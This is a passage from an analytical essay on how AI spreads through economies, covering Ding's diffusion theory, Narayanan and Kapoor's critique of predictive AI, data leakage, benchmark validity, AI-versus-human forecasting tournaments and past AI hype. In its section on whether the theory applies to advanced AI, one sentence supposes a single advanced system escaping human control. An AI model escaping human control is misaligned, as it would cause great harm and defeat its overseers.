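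Wei and Solingen are more concerned about how to recognise good skill infrastructure. If researchers call a country's institutions effective because its technology spread, they can't then use those institutions to explain the spread. Ding concedes that he does not specify exactly which arrangements work. He says their form has changed, from evening lectures to computer science degrees, while their function has stayed the same. His answer is reasonable as history, but it gives a government little guidance on whether to create more AI degree courses, retrain nurses and accountants, or do something else.

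Another reviewer, David Kang of the University of Southern California, thinks Japan was too small to overtake the United States. He puts Japan's population at about a third of America's, so to match American output, each Japanese person would have had to produce about three times as much as each American. China has four times as many people as the United States and could match American output by producing a quarter as much per person.

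Ding replies that Japan had about half the American population, and that he judges great powers by both size and efficiency. Switzerland is efficient but small, and a poor country with a huge population must spend much of its output on its people's needs. He says that in the early 1990s Japan reached 85 per cent of US output per person and 71 per cent of total US output, while China's total output is now about 65 per cent of that of the US.

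His two figures for Japan are inconsistent. A country with half as many people and 85 per cent of the output per person would have an economy about 43 per cent as large. The figures probably use different methods of converting yen into dollars, and the choice can change how close a rival Japan appears to be. Kang's point about size is therefore stronger than Ding's reply suggests, although it can't explain why Japan's output per person also stopped catching up.

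### China's record of spreading technology

In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding argues that people who assess China's AI focus too much on the country's capacity to produce new advances and too little on its capacity to spread them. He thinks China is weaker at spreading them, and cites regulatory obstacles, a shortage of skills and the country's limited adoption of earlier information technologies. He also told The Wire China that the United States is better at spreading key technologies.

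Some of Ding's evidence concerns how China makes decisions. Its government has tried to introduce an AI degree across its whole university system, which reminds him of Japan's centralised software courses. It also leads in setting technical standards, whereas American companies mostly set their own. Ding borrows a phrase from Paul David, who called a government in this position a "blind giant" because it has the most power over a technology's direction when it knows least about the technology. Such a government may commit the country to a version that soon goes out of date.

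The Soviet Union had an even larger gap between invention and use. It trained many scientists, spent heavily on research and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. But a 1969 CIA report that Ding cites found that the Soviet planned economy had no quick, natural way for new methods to spread. The country did not computerise on a large scale, and its productivity stagnated.

China may not follow this pattern. Kang notes that, according to Ding's own book, rising total factor productivity produced 78 per cent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007. An economy that was bad at absorbing new methods would have struggled to achieve that, although much of the gain may have come from economic reforms. The Chinese government also seems interested in diffusion. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen discusses a paper he wrote with Meg Rithmire of Harvard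 Business School about what they call China's "diffusion-forward" AI strategy.

A strategy doesn't guarantee that companies will use AI well, and Ding would probably say that Beijing's enthusiasm is part of the problem. But his case against China relies heavily on the country's record of adopting earlier technologies. If Chinese companies find chatbots easier to adopt than they found business software, that record will be a poor guide.

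### What the 2025 essay took from Ding

Narayanan and Kapoor cite Ding under the first figure of *AI as Normal Technology*, and his histories give some support to the paper's sequence from methods to applications to diffusion. Britain had cheap wrought iron decades before it had many iron machines, and Germany's laboratories were not enough to make it the leading economy.

Kapoor took the warning against an "innovation fallacy" from Ding, who uses it more specifically to explain why Americans twice overestimated a rival. They counted Soviet doctorates in the 1950s and Japanese exports in the 1980s, and both times paid too little attention to how the rest of the economy used technology. Someone who judges the effects of AI by the newest model's test scores may be making a similar mistake. But the Americans misjudged which country would lead, while Kapoor and Narayanan mostly warn about misjudging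 how soon AI will change any country.

The essay's advice that governments should promote diffusion also draws on Ding's work, which makes more specific proposals. He suggests paying community colleges to train people who can adapt existing AI models to a particular industry, even if they could never build a leading model. He would give small businesses and ordinary universities better access to computing power. Governments could also give small companies "innovation vouchers" to spend on help from universities or more advanced firms. He thinks the United States should keep welcoming Chinese students, because many of them become AI engineers there.

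Drezner thinks the book ignores the politics of such policies, whose benefits arrive decades later, after the politicians who funded them have left office. Ding adds that the benefits are spread over so many people that few have much reason to lobby for the policies, while a subsidy for chipmakers has obvious winners. He suggests that decentralised systems may cope better. As an example of a long-term investment that politicians did approve, he cites the training programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, a US law that subsidises the semiconductor industry. But the law attached training to a subsidy for a leading sector, so it also illustrates how hard it is to win support for diffusion alone.

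Ding's theory also implies that the essay's forecast of decades depends partly on how countries train people. If Britain, Germany and the United States spread similar technologies at different speeds because they trained people differently, better training can shorten the delay. A country that successfully followed Narayanan and Kapoor's advice would see the effects of AI sooner than their forecast suggests.

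### Does the theory apply to advanced AI?

In 2022, Ding told Stanford HAI that if AI followed earlier general-purpose technologies, its effect on national productivity might not appear for four decades. Counting from the machine-learning breakthroughs of the 2010s, that would be the 2050s. In October 2025, he wrote in his reply to the reviewers that the United States was well placed to win the race to spread AI, but that its policymakers were fixated on keeping the newest advances from China. In an early 2026 interview with the South China Morning Post, which a blog reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026), he still expected the spread of AI to take decades, and argued that this "diffusion marathon" would decide the contest.

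He also told EIG in 2024 that people could reasonably think AI was different because it might speed up its own development, but that putting it to commercial use would be "a little messier than that". Organisations would still have to adapt, and people would have to deploy and monitor the systems. Narayanan and Kapoor give a similar answer. This is his judgement about AI and not a finding from his historical cases, since the iron machines in those cases could not reorganise the factories that used them.

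AI could also weaken the theory's account of skills. In the earlier revolutions, companies needed engineers because the technology was hard to use. People can now describe a task to an AI system in ordinary language, and the system may write the software an engineer would have written. Ding accepts that adopting AI may depend partly on creativity and clear communication. If so, a large supply of engineers would give a country less of an advantage than it did in 1900, and countries with weak technical education could catch up faster than his theory predicts. But banks and hospitals may still need engineers to make AI reliable enough to use.

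A more basic limit is that Ding's theory explains only relative power. If every country spread AI through its economy in five years, AI would transform all of them, but none would gain on the others, so the theory would predict no change in which country leads. It would predict the same if every country took fifty years. Ding could therefore be right that faster diffusion helps a country overtake its rivals, but that wouldn't help us predict how long AI will take to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor have to base that prediction on the delays he found in earlier technologies.

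Like the history of electrification, his theory offers little support for the view's claims about safety. National productivity changes only when many workplaces change, but a single advanced system that escaped human control could do great harm without changing how most companies work. Having more trained engineers in ordinary firms would help with the recovery, but would do little to prevent a laboratory from building the system.

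The same gap appears in military uses. Ding says he concentrates on economic power because countries can turn it into military strength. That reasoning holds well over several decades, but a government can also use a new weapon long before the technology behind it has spread through the economy. Wei and Solingen ask whether war drives the spread of technology, which would reverse part of Ding's sequence. The Soviet Union is the most awkward example for anyone reassured by slow diffusion. Its failure to computerise helps explain why its economy fell behind, as Ding argues, but it had enough scientists and money to build nuclear missiles that could reach the United States.

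## Why did the authors come to distrust AI that predicts people's futures?

Narayanan and Kapoor took their account of how technologies spread from other scholars, but many of their doubts about AI come from their own research, going back to Narayanan's November 2019 talk, *How to recognize AI snake oil*. He argued that much of what companies sold as AI "does not and cannot work". His first example was software marketed as able to judge job applicants from the body language and speech patterns in a 30-second video, ignoring what they said. He called it "an elaborate random number generator". People downloaded the slides tens of thousands of times, according to *Introducing the AI Snake Oil book project*, and the talk grew into the book *AI Snake Oil*.

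Narayanan attributed the success of such products to the breadth of the term "AI". Some of the technologies it covers had made remarkable progress, such as AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go. Companies then put the same label on products that had nothing in common with AlphaGo. To separate the two kinds of technology, he sorted applications by the kind of task.

| Task | Examples | Verdict in 2019 | Reason |
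|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Recognising faces, transcribing speech, reading medical scans | Genuine, rapid progress | There is a right answer to learn |
| Automating judgement | Detecting spam or hate speech, grading essays | Imperfect but improving | Reasonable people disagree about the answer |
| Predicting social outcomes | Reoffending, job performance, terrorist risk | Fundamentally dubious | Nobody can see the future |

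He called this breakdown crude and incomplete. Generative AI hardly appears in it, except for deepfakes, which he placed next to perception.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Narayanan's main evidence about social outcomes was a competition run by the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues, who published the results in 2020. It used data from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families through interviews and home visits. Competitors received data collected from each child's birth to age 9 and had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and "grit" (perseverance), the household's material hardship, and whether the family had faced eviction, a parent had lost a job, or a parent had taken job training.

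The competition attracted 457 researchers, and 160 teams submitted predictions. They had about 13,000 variables for each family. The organisers kept some families' outcomes hidden until the end, so nobody could adjust a model to fit them. They scored each model by a measure called *R*²:

*R*² = 1 − (the model's total squared error / the total squared error from predicting the average for everyone)

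A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average scores 0. Narayanan said most people expected the best models to score between 0.5 and 0.8. The best scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Regression, a standard statistical method about a hundred years old, did almost as well using only four variables.

The eviction scores show how small the gain was. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a paper on measuring predictive accuracy, reports that about 6 per cent of families in the training data had faced eviction. Predicting a 6 per cent chance for every family gives an average squared error of 0.0564, and a model with an *R*² of 0.05 reduces this only to about 0.0536. The paper also warns against comparing *R*² across outcomes, because job losses and job training were much more common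 than evictions.

Narayanan found a similar pattern in criminal justice. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, draws on 137 variables. In a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, it was right 65 per cent of the time, while a formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous offences was right 67 per cent. COMPAS's accuracy at predicting crime may be even lower, because the data record arrests rather than crimes, so the tool is partly predicting whom the police will arrest.

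Narayanan concluded from this that AI is not substantially better at predicting social outcomes than adding up points for a few facts by hand. In his notes he accepted that simple formulas often predict better than experienced professionals, who may judge the same case differently on different days. But he objected that complex AI made decisions harder to explain without making them more accurate. He preferred a system like penalty points on a driving licence, which drivers can count for themselves.

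He also called his claim falsifiable and said he would change his mind if the evidence changed. The competition does not rule that out, because the models could have scored poorly for two reasons. The data may have lacked important information, such as an accident when the child was 12, or included too few families for the models to learn from. Adding families would help only with the second problem. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, looked for causes by interviewing 40 families at length, and suggested that their findings may apply broadly.

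Better kinds of data can help too. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and educational attainment. The predictions were about as accurate as those based on genetic data or expert assessments, or better. The study covered only one group of people from one country, and cognitive ability is easier to detect in an essay than an eviction six years later. But the result suggests that some of the limits Narayanan described came from survey data rather than from how unpredictable people's lives are.

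### Decisions based on predictions

Kapoor joined this work after taking a course on the limits to prediction that Narayanan and Salganik taught in 2020. According to *Introducing the AI Snake Oil book*, teachers and students found strong limits in nearly every attempt to predict the social world. Kapoor and Narayanan then worked with Angelina Wang and Solon Barocas to study what happens when organisations act on such predictions. Their paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, covers the use of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their future behaviour or outcomes. Governments use it to choose which families to investigate for child maltreatment, banks use it to approve loans, and employers use it to hire.

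The four researchers read 387 news articles, reports and descriptions of machine-learning competitions and found 47 applications, according to their summary, *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*. They selected the eight with the most serious consequences and checked them against seven criticisms from earlier research.

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Knowing that a student will probably drop out doesn't tell a college what would help.
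- Organisations often can't measure what they care about, as when courts use arrests to stand for crimes.
- The people a system judges may differ from the people in its training data.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict accurately.
- A system may work worse for some groups than for others, and technical adjustments don't fully solve this.
- People have trouble contesting a decision they can't understand, and a proper appeals process would use up much of the money that automation saves.
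- People change their behaviour to get a better score. Job applicants, for example, learn what video software seems to like.

All seven criticisms applied to all eight applications. This is less surprising given that the researchers chose criticisms of prediction in general, and supplied their own arguments where earlier studies had not examined an application. Several of the criticisms also apply to the hand-scored points systems that Narayanan recommended, since one based on past arrests has the same problem as an AI system that uses arrest data. The paper therefore makes a good case for its main recommendation, that developers should have to prove their systems work, and it includes 27 questions to ask them. But it doesn't establish that the alternatives are better.

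### Why the test results looked so good

Many published results made these systems look better than they were. Kapoor and Narayanan traced part of the gap to data leakage, in which a model learns from information that it won't have in real use. In a 2023 paper in the journal *Patterns*, they counted 17 fields in which researchers had found leakage, affecting 294 papers.

Kapoor and Narayanan examined one field, civil war prediction, in detail. Several studies had reported that complex models did much better than logistic regression, the usual formula for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. In some of these studies, researchers had filled gaps in the data before separating the training years from the test years, so the training data contained information about the test years. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression.

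Hospitals had a similar problem with a sepsis model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. It missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases. It also raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis.

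Wong and colleagues also measured how often the model gave a higher risk score to a patient with sepsis than to a patient without it. Random guessing would do so 50 per cent of the time. Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent, but the Michigan team found 63 per cent.

In the essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan trace a fault in Epic's sepsis model to one of its variables, which was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. The model could therefore do well in testing by detecting cases that doctors had already diagnosed, which would not help a doctor who had yet to make the diagnosis. They say such mistakes are hard to catch in complex models with many variables. But Epic's model was a type of logistic regression, which is an old method, so keeping to old methods would not have prevented a mistake in the choice of variables.

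### From failed predictions to slow adoption

In their 2025 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan use the survey of predictive applications as evidence of slow uptake. They round the 47 applications to "about 50" and report that most use decades-old statistical methods, usually regression with a small set of hand-picked variables. Few use somewhat newer methods, such as combining many decision trees, and none use transformers, the design behind today's language models. They conclude that in these areas "AI diffusion lags decades behind innovation", and give safety as a major reason, because complex models are harder to test for every situation in which people may use them.

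Their own earlier research suggests a simpler explanation. If a regression with four variables predicts a child's future almost as well as the best machine learning, a child welfare agency that uses regression has no reason to switch, like the farmers in Griliches's studies for whom hybrid corn was not profitable. The survey may therefore show how little modern methods improve this kind of prediction. If so, we can't infer from it how slowly a hospital would adopt an AI system that clearly worked better than its current one.

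Safety rules slow adoption in some of these fields. Kapoor and Narayanan cite US regulation of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act, which sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. But their survey covers systems that an organisation chooses and installs. A doctor or lawyer can consult a chatbot without waiting for their employer to adopt a new system, so generative AI can enter high-stakes work in a way that a sepsis model could not.

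They extend the argument to generative AI with two failures that developers missed in testing. Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because nobody had expected people to talk to it for so long. Google's Gemini image generator produced embarrassing images of historical figures, seemingly because its developers had never tried such requests. Both failures illustrate inadequate testing, but developers could fix them, and neither has anything to do with the unpredictability of people's lives.

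Narayanan's 2019 talk contains the best argument against applying its conclusions to generative AI. He warned that success at Go was no evidence that software could predict job performance, because the two tasks were so different. For the same reason, failure to predict job performance is no evidence that software can't write a program or prove a theorem. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on what happens after someone writes it. His distrust of predictive AI was well founded, but it gives almost no reason to expect generative AI to disappoint.

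### The distrust of benchmarks

His and Kapoor's experience with misleading tests carries over better. In 2025 they argued that AI benchmarks lack "construct validity", meaning they don't measure what people take them to measure. Unlike leakage, which makes a score false, this problem can occur even when the score is accurate, because the benchmark tests the wrong task. For example, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored among the top tenth of candidates on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law.

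Kapoor and Narayanan think the most important tasks are usually the hardest to score. A test can easily check whether a model has sorted legal requests by area of law, because each request has a correct category. There is no single correct way to write a legal filing, and good lawyers would disagree about strategy, but automating filings would change the profession far more than automating the sorting. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore prefer uplift studies of professionals doing realistic work, which in 2025 generally found modest benefits.

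They make the same criticism of forecasts about AI. Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 95 per cent chance that machines would reach "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exam performance in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters need precise definitions to settle who was right, but these can leave out most of what people wanted to know.

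This is a sound warning about any single score, but it has become a weaker reason to expect little from AI. Models now do long software projects and original mathematics, which are much closer to professional work than an exam is. Forecasting is also an unusually good test, because the answer to a question about a future event can't have leaked into the training data, and some people forecast events for a living.

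### The forecasting prediction

Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

They reasoned that geopolitical events have a high "irreducible error", which no forecaster can remove, and that trained people are already close to this limit. Forecasters often measure error by the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance *p* and the forecaster says *f*, the expected score is:

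*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

If a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning, even a perfect forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Someone who says 60 per cent expects 0.22. If good human forecasters are usually this close to the true probability, even a superhuman AI could improve on them very little.

Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to give humans the best possible Brier score. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan replied that their claim wasn't about biology, since people forecast well because of their tools and training. They added that the irreducible error isn't fixed, since better polls, for example, lead to better forecasts. They argued that forecasting differs from chess, where massive calculation gives a computer a decisive advantage.

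The argument's weakest point, as the reply shows, is that the true chance in the formula depends on what a forecaster knows, so a forecaster who reads more can reduce the supposedly irreducible part. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, described how an AI agent had read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files, and estimated that AI could do in half an hour research that would take him a week. He works with Preseen, the company that makes the agent, but a year earlier he had written that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters. The essay treats human slowness as irrelevant to most tasks, but in forecasting, speed lets AI examine far more evidence.

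The prediction also needs a clearer rule about which tools the humans may use. Kapoor and Narayanan allow them "simple automated tools", and the guide adds that advances in AI may improve both sides. But if the humans may consult the best AI forecaster, they can copy its answer, and AI can never beat them by much, however capable it becomes.

### How the prediction stands in late 2026

The most direct evidence comes from tournaments in which Metaculus compares AI forecasting systems, or bots, with ten professional human forecasters. Metaculus combines the ten humans' forecasts into one team forecast and does the same for the ten best bots. The bots can't see the humans' answers. In the scores below, zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better. The latest figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

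| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant human win? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The bots showed no clear improvement for four seasons and then almost caught up within a year. By summer 2026 the gap was far too small to distinguish from luck. Nine of the ten best individual humans beat every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer.

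ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a similar result. It compares AI with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* estimated that the humans were ahead by about a year of AI progress and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. In July, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best one, from Cassi AI, also ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which often require judgement about one-off events.

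Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed this in *Not So Fast*. The human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, in which the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* says about eight people answered each question, while Good Judgment's own projects use at least 16. AI systems may also have copied the prediction markets. When researchers showed GPT-4.5 the market prices, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994.

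The company has a commercial interest, but its complaint about teams is directly relevant to the claim by Kapoor and Narayanan, who give particular weight to teams. Metaculus avoids relying on old human scores because its professionals compete every season. But its human team is a statistical combination of ten forecasts, not a group that discusses the questions. Neither test is limited to geopolitics. For example, the Metaculus questions in spring 2026 included how many cars Tesla would deliver.

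Kapoor and Narayanan's example was elections, but the best recent comparison of election forecasts did not include AI. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) scored forecasts for 16 US Senate races on the day before the vote. Alaska was still undecided, but the superforecasters had a better Brier score than the prediction market Polymarket whichever party won there. If the Democrat won, the scores were 0.086 and 0.101. Sixteen races are too few to settle much, but the result suggests that a large market with real money at stake had not reached the limit of how accurately the races could be predicted.

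The prediction has held so far, but only narrowly. AI has caught up with trained human forecasters on standard questions, and no careful comparison has shown it to be meaningfully better. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes slightly further, saying AI forecasters now "equal or beat" top humans on these questions. But he says experts still think AI is worse than superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

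Parity between AI and human forecasters can't by itself show whether Kapoor and Narayanan are right about the limit. If people are already close to it, AI should rise to their level and then stop. The small change between spring and summer 2026 is consistent with that, but also with one slow season in a continuing rise. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in July 2026, Alexander called the prediction "a great test case" and expected a decisive answer within two years. A fair test would compare current AI systems with human teams that discuss their forecasts, using several hundred geopolitical questions and an agreed limit on the tools the humans may use.

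Even if AI never forecasts better than the best humans, it will make forecasts as accurate as theirs much cheaper. Alexander paid $8 for a forecast that took five minutes. A team of superforecasters might have charged tens of thousands of dollars to study the same question for weeks. Kapoor and Narayanan predict only how accurate AI can become, so they could be right even if most institutions that now pay for human forecasts stop doing so.

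## What did earlier waves of AI hype teach the authors?

AI researchers have been making bold promises since the 1950s, and Narayanan and Kapoor's caution comes partly from how those promises turned out. In 1955 four scientists proposed the summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do.

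The funders of AI research lost patience. In 1966 a committee advising the US government reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much, and most federal funding for it soon stopped. In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to assess the whole field. His 1973 report approved of industrial automation and computer models of the brain, but he thought work on general-purpose robots had achieved very little.

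Lighthill's main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". If a robot has ten possible actions at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and ten billion ten-step plans. Programs that searched through possible plans could therefore solve puzzles in a laboratory but not problems of a realistic size. After the report, Britain cut its support for AI research at all but a few universities, and the US Defense Department's research agency also reduced its spending on AI.

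Researchers now call such a collapse in funding an "AI winter". Another came in the late 1980s, after companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. The systems were expensive to update and failed on cases their rules did not cover.

The methods themselves fell short in both winters. This is a good reason to distrust researchers' timetables, but it only weakly supports the claim that society is slow to absorb a technology that works. The winters also give sceptics reason to be cautious, because machine translation eventually became very good, and neural networks, which many researchers had given up on by the 1970s, are the basis of today's AI.

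### The radiologists who kept their jobs

A 2016 forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, is a more useful case for the 2025 essay. He said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because software would obviously outperform them within five years. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan contrasts this with projections that radiology will grow for decades. According to Prospect, by 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55 per cent more radiologists than when Hinton spoke, and Hinton had withdrawn the prediction.

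In his slides, Narayanan suggests that nobody has identified a capability at which radiologists outperform AI, but that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Radiologists also advise other doctors, decide which scans a patient needs and carry out some procedures. Hinton could therefore have been wrong about the profession even if he was roughly right about the software.

Narayanan returned to the case of radiology in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. He said that radiologists have adopted AI enthusiastically and that demand for scans rises when they become faster and cheaper. If AI cut the time a radiologist spends on each scan by 30 per cent, a hospital would need 43 per cent more scans to keep the same number of radiologists busy. But an ageing population would have needed more scans anyway, so the growth in jobs shows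 that AI has not replaced radiologists but doesn't show that it created work for them.

He gave two similar examples. AI could translate almost as well as people nearly a decade ago, but the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and hired more tellers. The second example is less reassuring now. Teller jobs survived cash machines for decades, but the number of American tellers has fallen a good deal since about 2010, as customers moved to online banking.

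A single famous mistake is also weak evidence about forecasts in general. In 2021, Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a forecast called *What 2026 looks like*. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say he has conceded that his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong. They conclude that capabilities are easier to predict than effects. Two forecasters are not much evidence either, but both cases fit the essay's distinction between what AI can do and what happens when people use it.

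### What the hype cycle describes

A popular picture of these swings is the "hype cycle", a graph of people's expectations of a technology over time, which Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research company Gartner, introduced in 1995. Expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations" after a breakthrough attracts attention, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" when early products disappoint, rise slowly as companies learn what the technology is good for, and then level off. Gartner's analysts place each technology on the hype cycle by judgement, whereas the S-shaped curve of adoption shows the number of users.

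Few technologies follow the whole curve. In 2013 Harro van Lente and colleagues compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and found that their patterns of hype and disappointment differed considerably. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts from 2000 to 2016 and found that only a handful of technologies had moved along the curve roughly as predicted. Dozens appeared for only one year. The Economist estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the full cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come out.

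The hype cycle is therefore a reasonable description of how expectations can change, but a poor way to forecast them. Someone who decides that a technology is in the trough still doesn't know whether it will recover. The curve is even less useful for predicting what engineers will achieve in the meantime.

For their 2019 book *Bubbles and Crashes*, Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch studied 88 technologies from the past 150 years and found that only some had produced a financial bubble. Bubbles were more likely when a technology's value was very uncertain, when investors could buy shares in companies that specialised in it, when many of those investors were inexperienced, and when the technology made a good story. Vinsel, who draws on their book, thinks the greatest uncertainty is usually about how useful the technology is.

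An AI bubble is also compatible with the view of AI as a normal technology. Shares in internet companies crashed in 2000, but the internet went on to change most industries. A crash in AI shares would show that investors had paid too much or expected profits too soon, but it would not settle how important AI will be.

### Why hype persists

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI Snake Oil*, use "hype vortex" for the way researchers, companies and journalists reinforce each other's exaggerations. One of their examples is a 2023 paper claiming that machine learning could predict hit songs with 97 per cent accuracy. Several news outlets reported that this could revolutionise the music industry. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the test data had leaked into the training data, and when they fixed the error, the model did no better than guessing.

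Research on COVID-19 had similar problems. A review of more than 400 papers on detecting the disease from chest X-rays and other scans found that none was clinically useful. In over a dozen of them, all the scans showing the disease came from adults and all the scans without it came from children, so the researchers had trained their software to tell adults from children.

Narayanan and Kapoor think researchers mostly fool themselves, while companies that sell useless AI usually know it doesn't work. In late 2019 a former researcher at a company that sold hiring software told Narayanan that people there knew the product was not very effective, and that the company had suppressed attempts to check its accuracy. He had this recent conversation in mind when he gave his talk on AI snake oil. Correcting flawed research does little to help, since in many fields studies that fail to replicate are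 cited more than those that do replicate.

According to *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online*, the book's last chapter also examines where the demand for snake oil comes from, and one of the chapter's headings identifies "broken institutions" as a source. For example, an employer with a thousand applicants for every job and no good way to choose between them will welcome the claim that software can do it.

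This account of why people exaggerate is convincing. It implies that they will keep doing so however good AI becomes, because scientists will still want attention and companies will still want customers. But it can't show which claims are false. A company with every reason to exaggerate may be telling the truth about its newest model, and the only way to find out is to test the model.

### The ladder of generality

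Narayanan and Kapoor describe their "ladder of generality" in a chapter on whether advanced AI threatens human survival. Each step on the ladder has made it easier to give a computer a new task.

| Step | What people have to do for a new task |
|---|---|
| Special-purpose machines | Build new hardware |
| Programmable computers | Set up the machine again, often by hand |
| Stored-program computers | Write a program and load it into memory |
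| Machine learning | Collect examples and choose which features matter |
| Deep learning | Collect many examples and let the system find the features |
| Pretrained models | Adapt an existing model with fewer examples |
| Instruction-tuned models | Describe the task in ordinary language |

*AI as Normal Technology* also uses the ladder to explain the optimism of the Dartmouth workshop. The pioneers had programmable machines and thought they lacked only the right software, but many more steps remained. Kapoor and Narayanan see a similar risk in claims that researchers are just one advance away from AI that can do everything, because what looks like one step may be several.

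They also deny that each step makes every application easier to build. Language models have made translation apps almost trivial to develop, but self-driving cars still needed years of road testing, because mistakes can do serious harm and simulations leave too much out. A reviewer in Jotwell uses the ladder to describe AI's slow spread through society, but it mainly describes progress in methods.

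The ladder is a stronger reason to avoid certainty than to expect long delays. Progress from the first stored-program computers to deep learning's success in 2012 took over sixty years, but reaching models that follow instructions took only about ten more. Researchers in 1956 were wrong about how many steps remained, but we can't infer from their mistake how many remain now or how long they will take.

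### From snake oil to normal technology

*AI Snake Oil* already contained part of the view that AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor called progress in generative AI "genuine and remarkable" and said they used chatbots in their own research. They pointed out that people stop calling a tool AI once it works reliably, as happened with spell-check. They hoped that self-driving cars would one day seem as ordinary as lifts, but thought predictive AI was unlikely to become "normalized" in this way.

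The main change in 2025 was from writing about AI's present and near-term effects, as the book did, to offering a framework for thinking about its future in *AI as Normal Technology*. The essay attracted so much attention that they renamed their newsletter, *AI Snake Oil*, after it in September 2025. They also announced a second book, which they planned to finish in late 2026. In November 2026 they and the researcher Rishi Bommasani announced a non-profit, STABL, to study what slows AI's effects on society.

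A general framework is harder to check than a claim about one product. Narayanan and Kapoor could rerun the analysis of hit songs and show that the result was wrong, but nobody can do the same for a forecast that AI will take decades to transform the economy.

Audrey Watters, a writer on education technology, criticised the change in a talk that November. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, asked what had happened between "snake oil" and "normal". She said AI still did not work as advertised, and suggested that people might simply have got used to the deception. She agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that predictions of doom leave people with no power over technology. But she thought the word "normal" also implied inevitability, as if technology always moves in one direction, which people call progress. She cited the historian David Noble, who argued that military and corporate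 interests had shaped industrial automation in postwar America.

Her first objection is unfair to the book, which mainly criticized predictive AI. Narayanan and Kapoor have not withdrawn that criticism, and a language model that writes working software is a different product from a tool marketed as able to judge applicants by their body language.

Her objection to the story of progress is stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor leave open how AI will change society, but they have little doubt that it will spread, writing in the guide that AI "is not going away". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that protecting the status quo for its own sake impedes progress, citing bans on AI legal advice as an example. A school or profession that wants to refuse AI would find more support in *AI Snake Oil* than in their later work.

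### Slow effects without a stall

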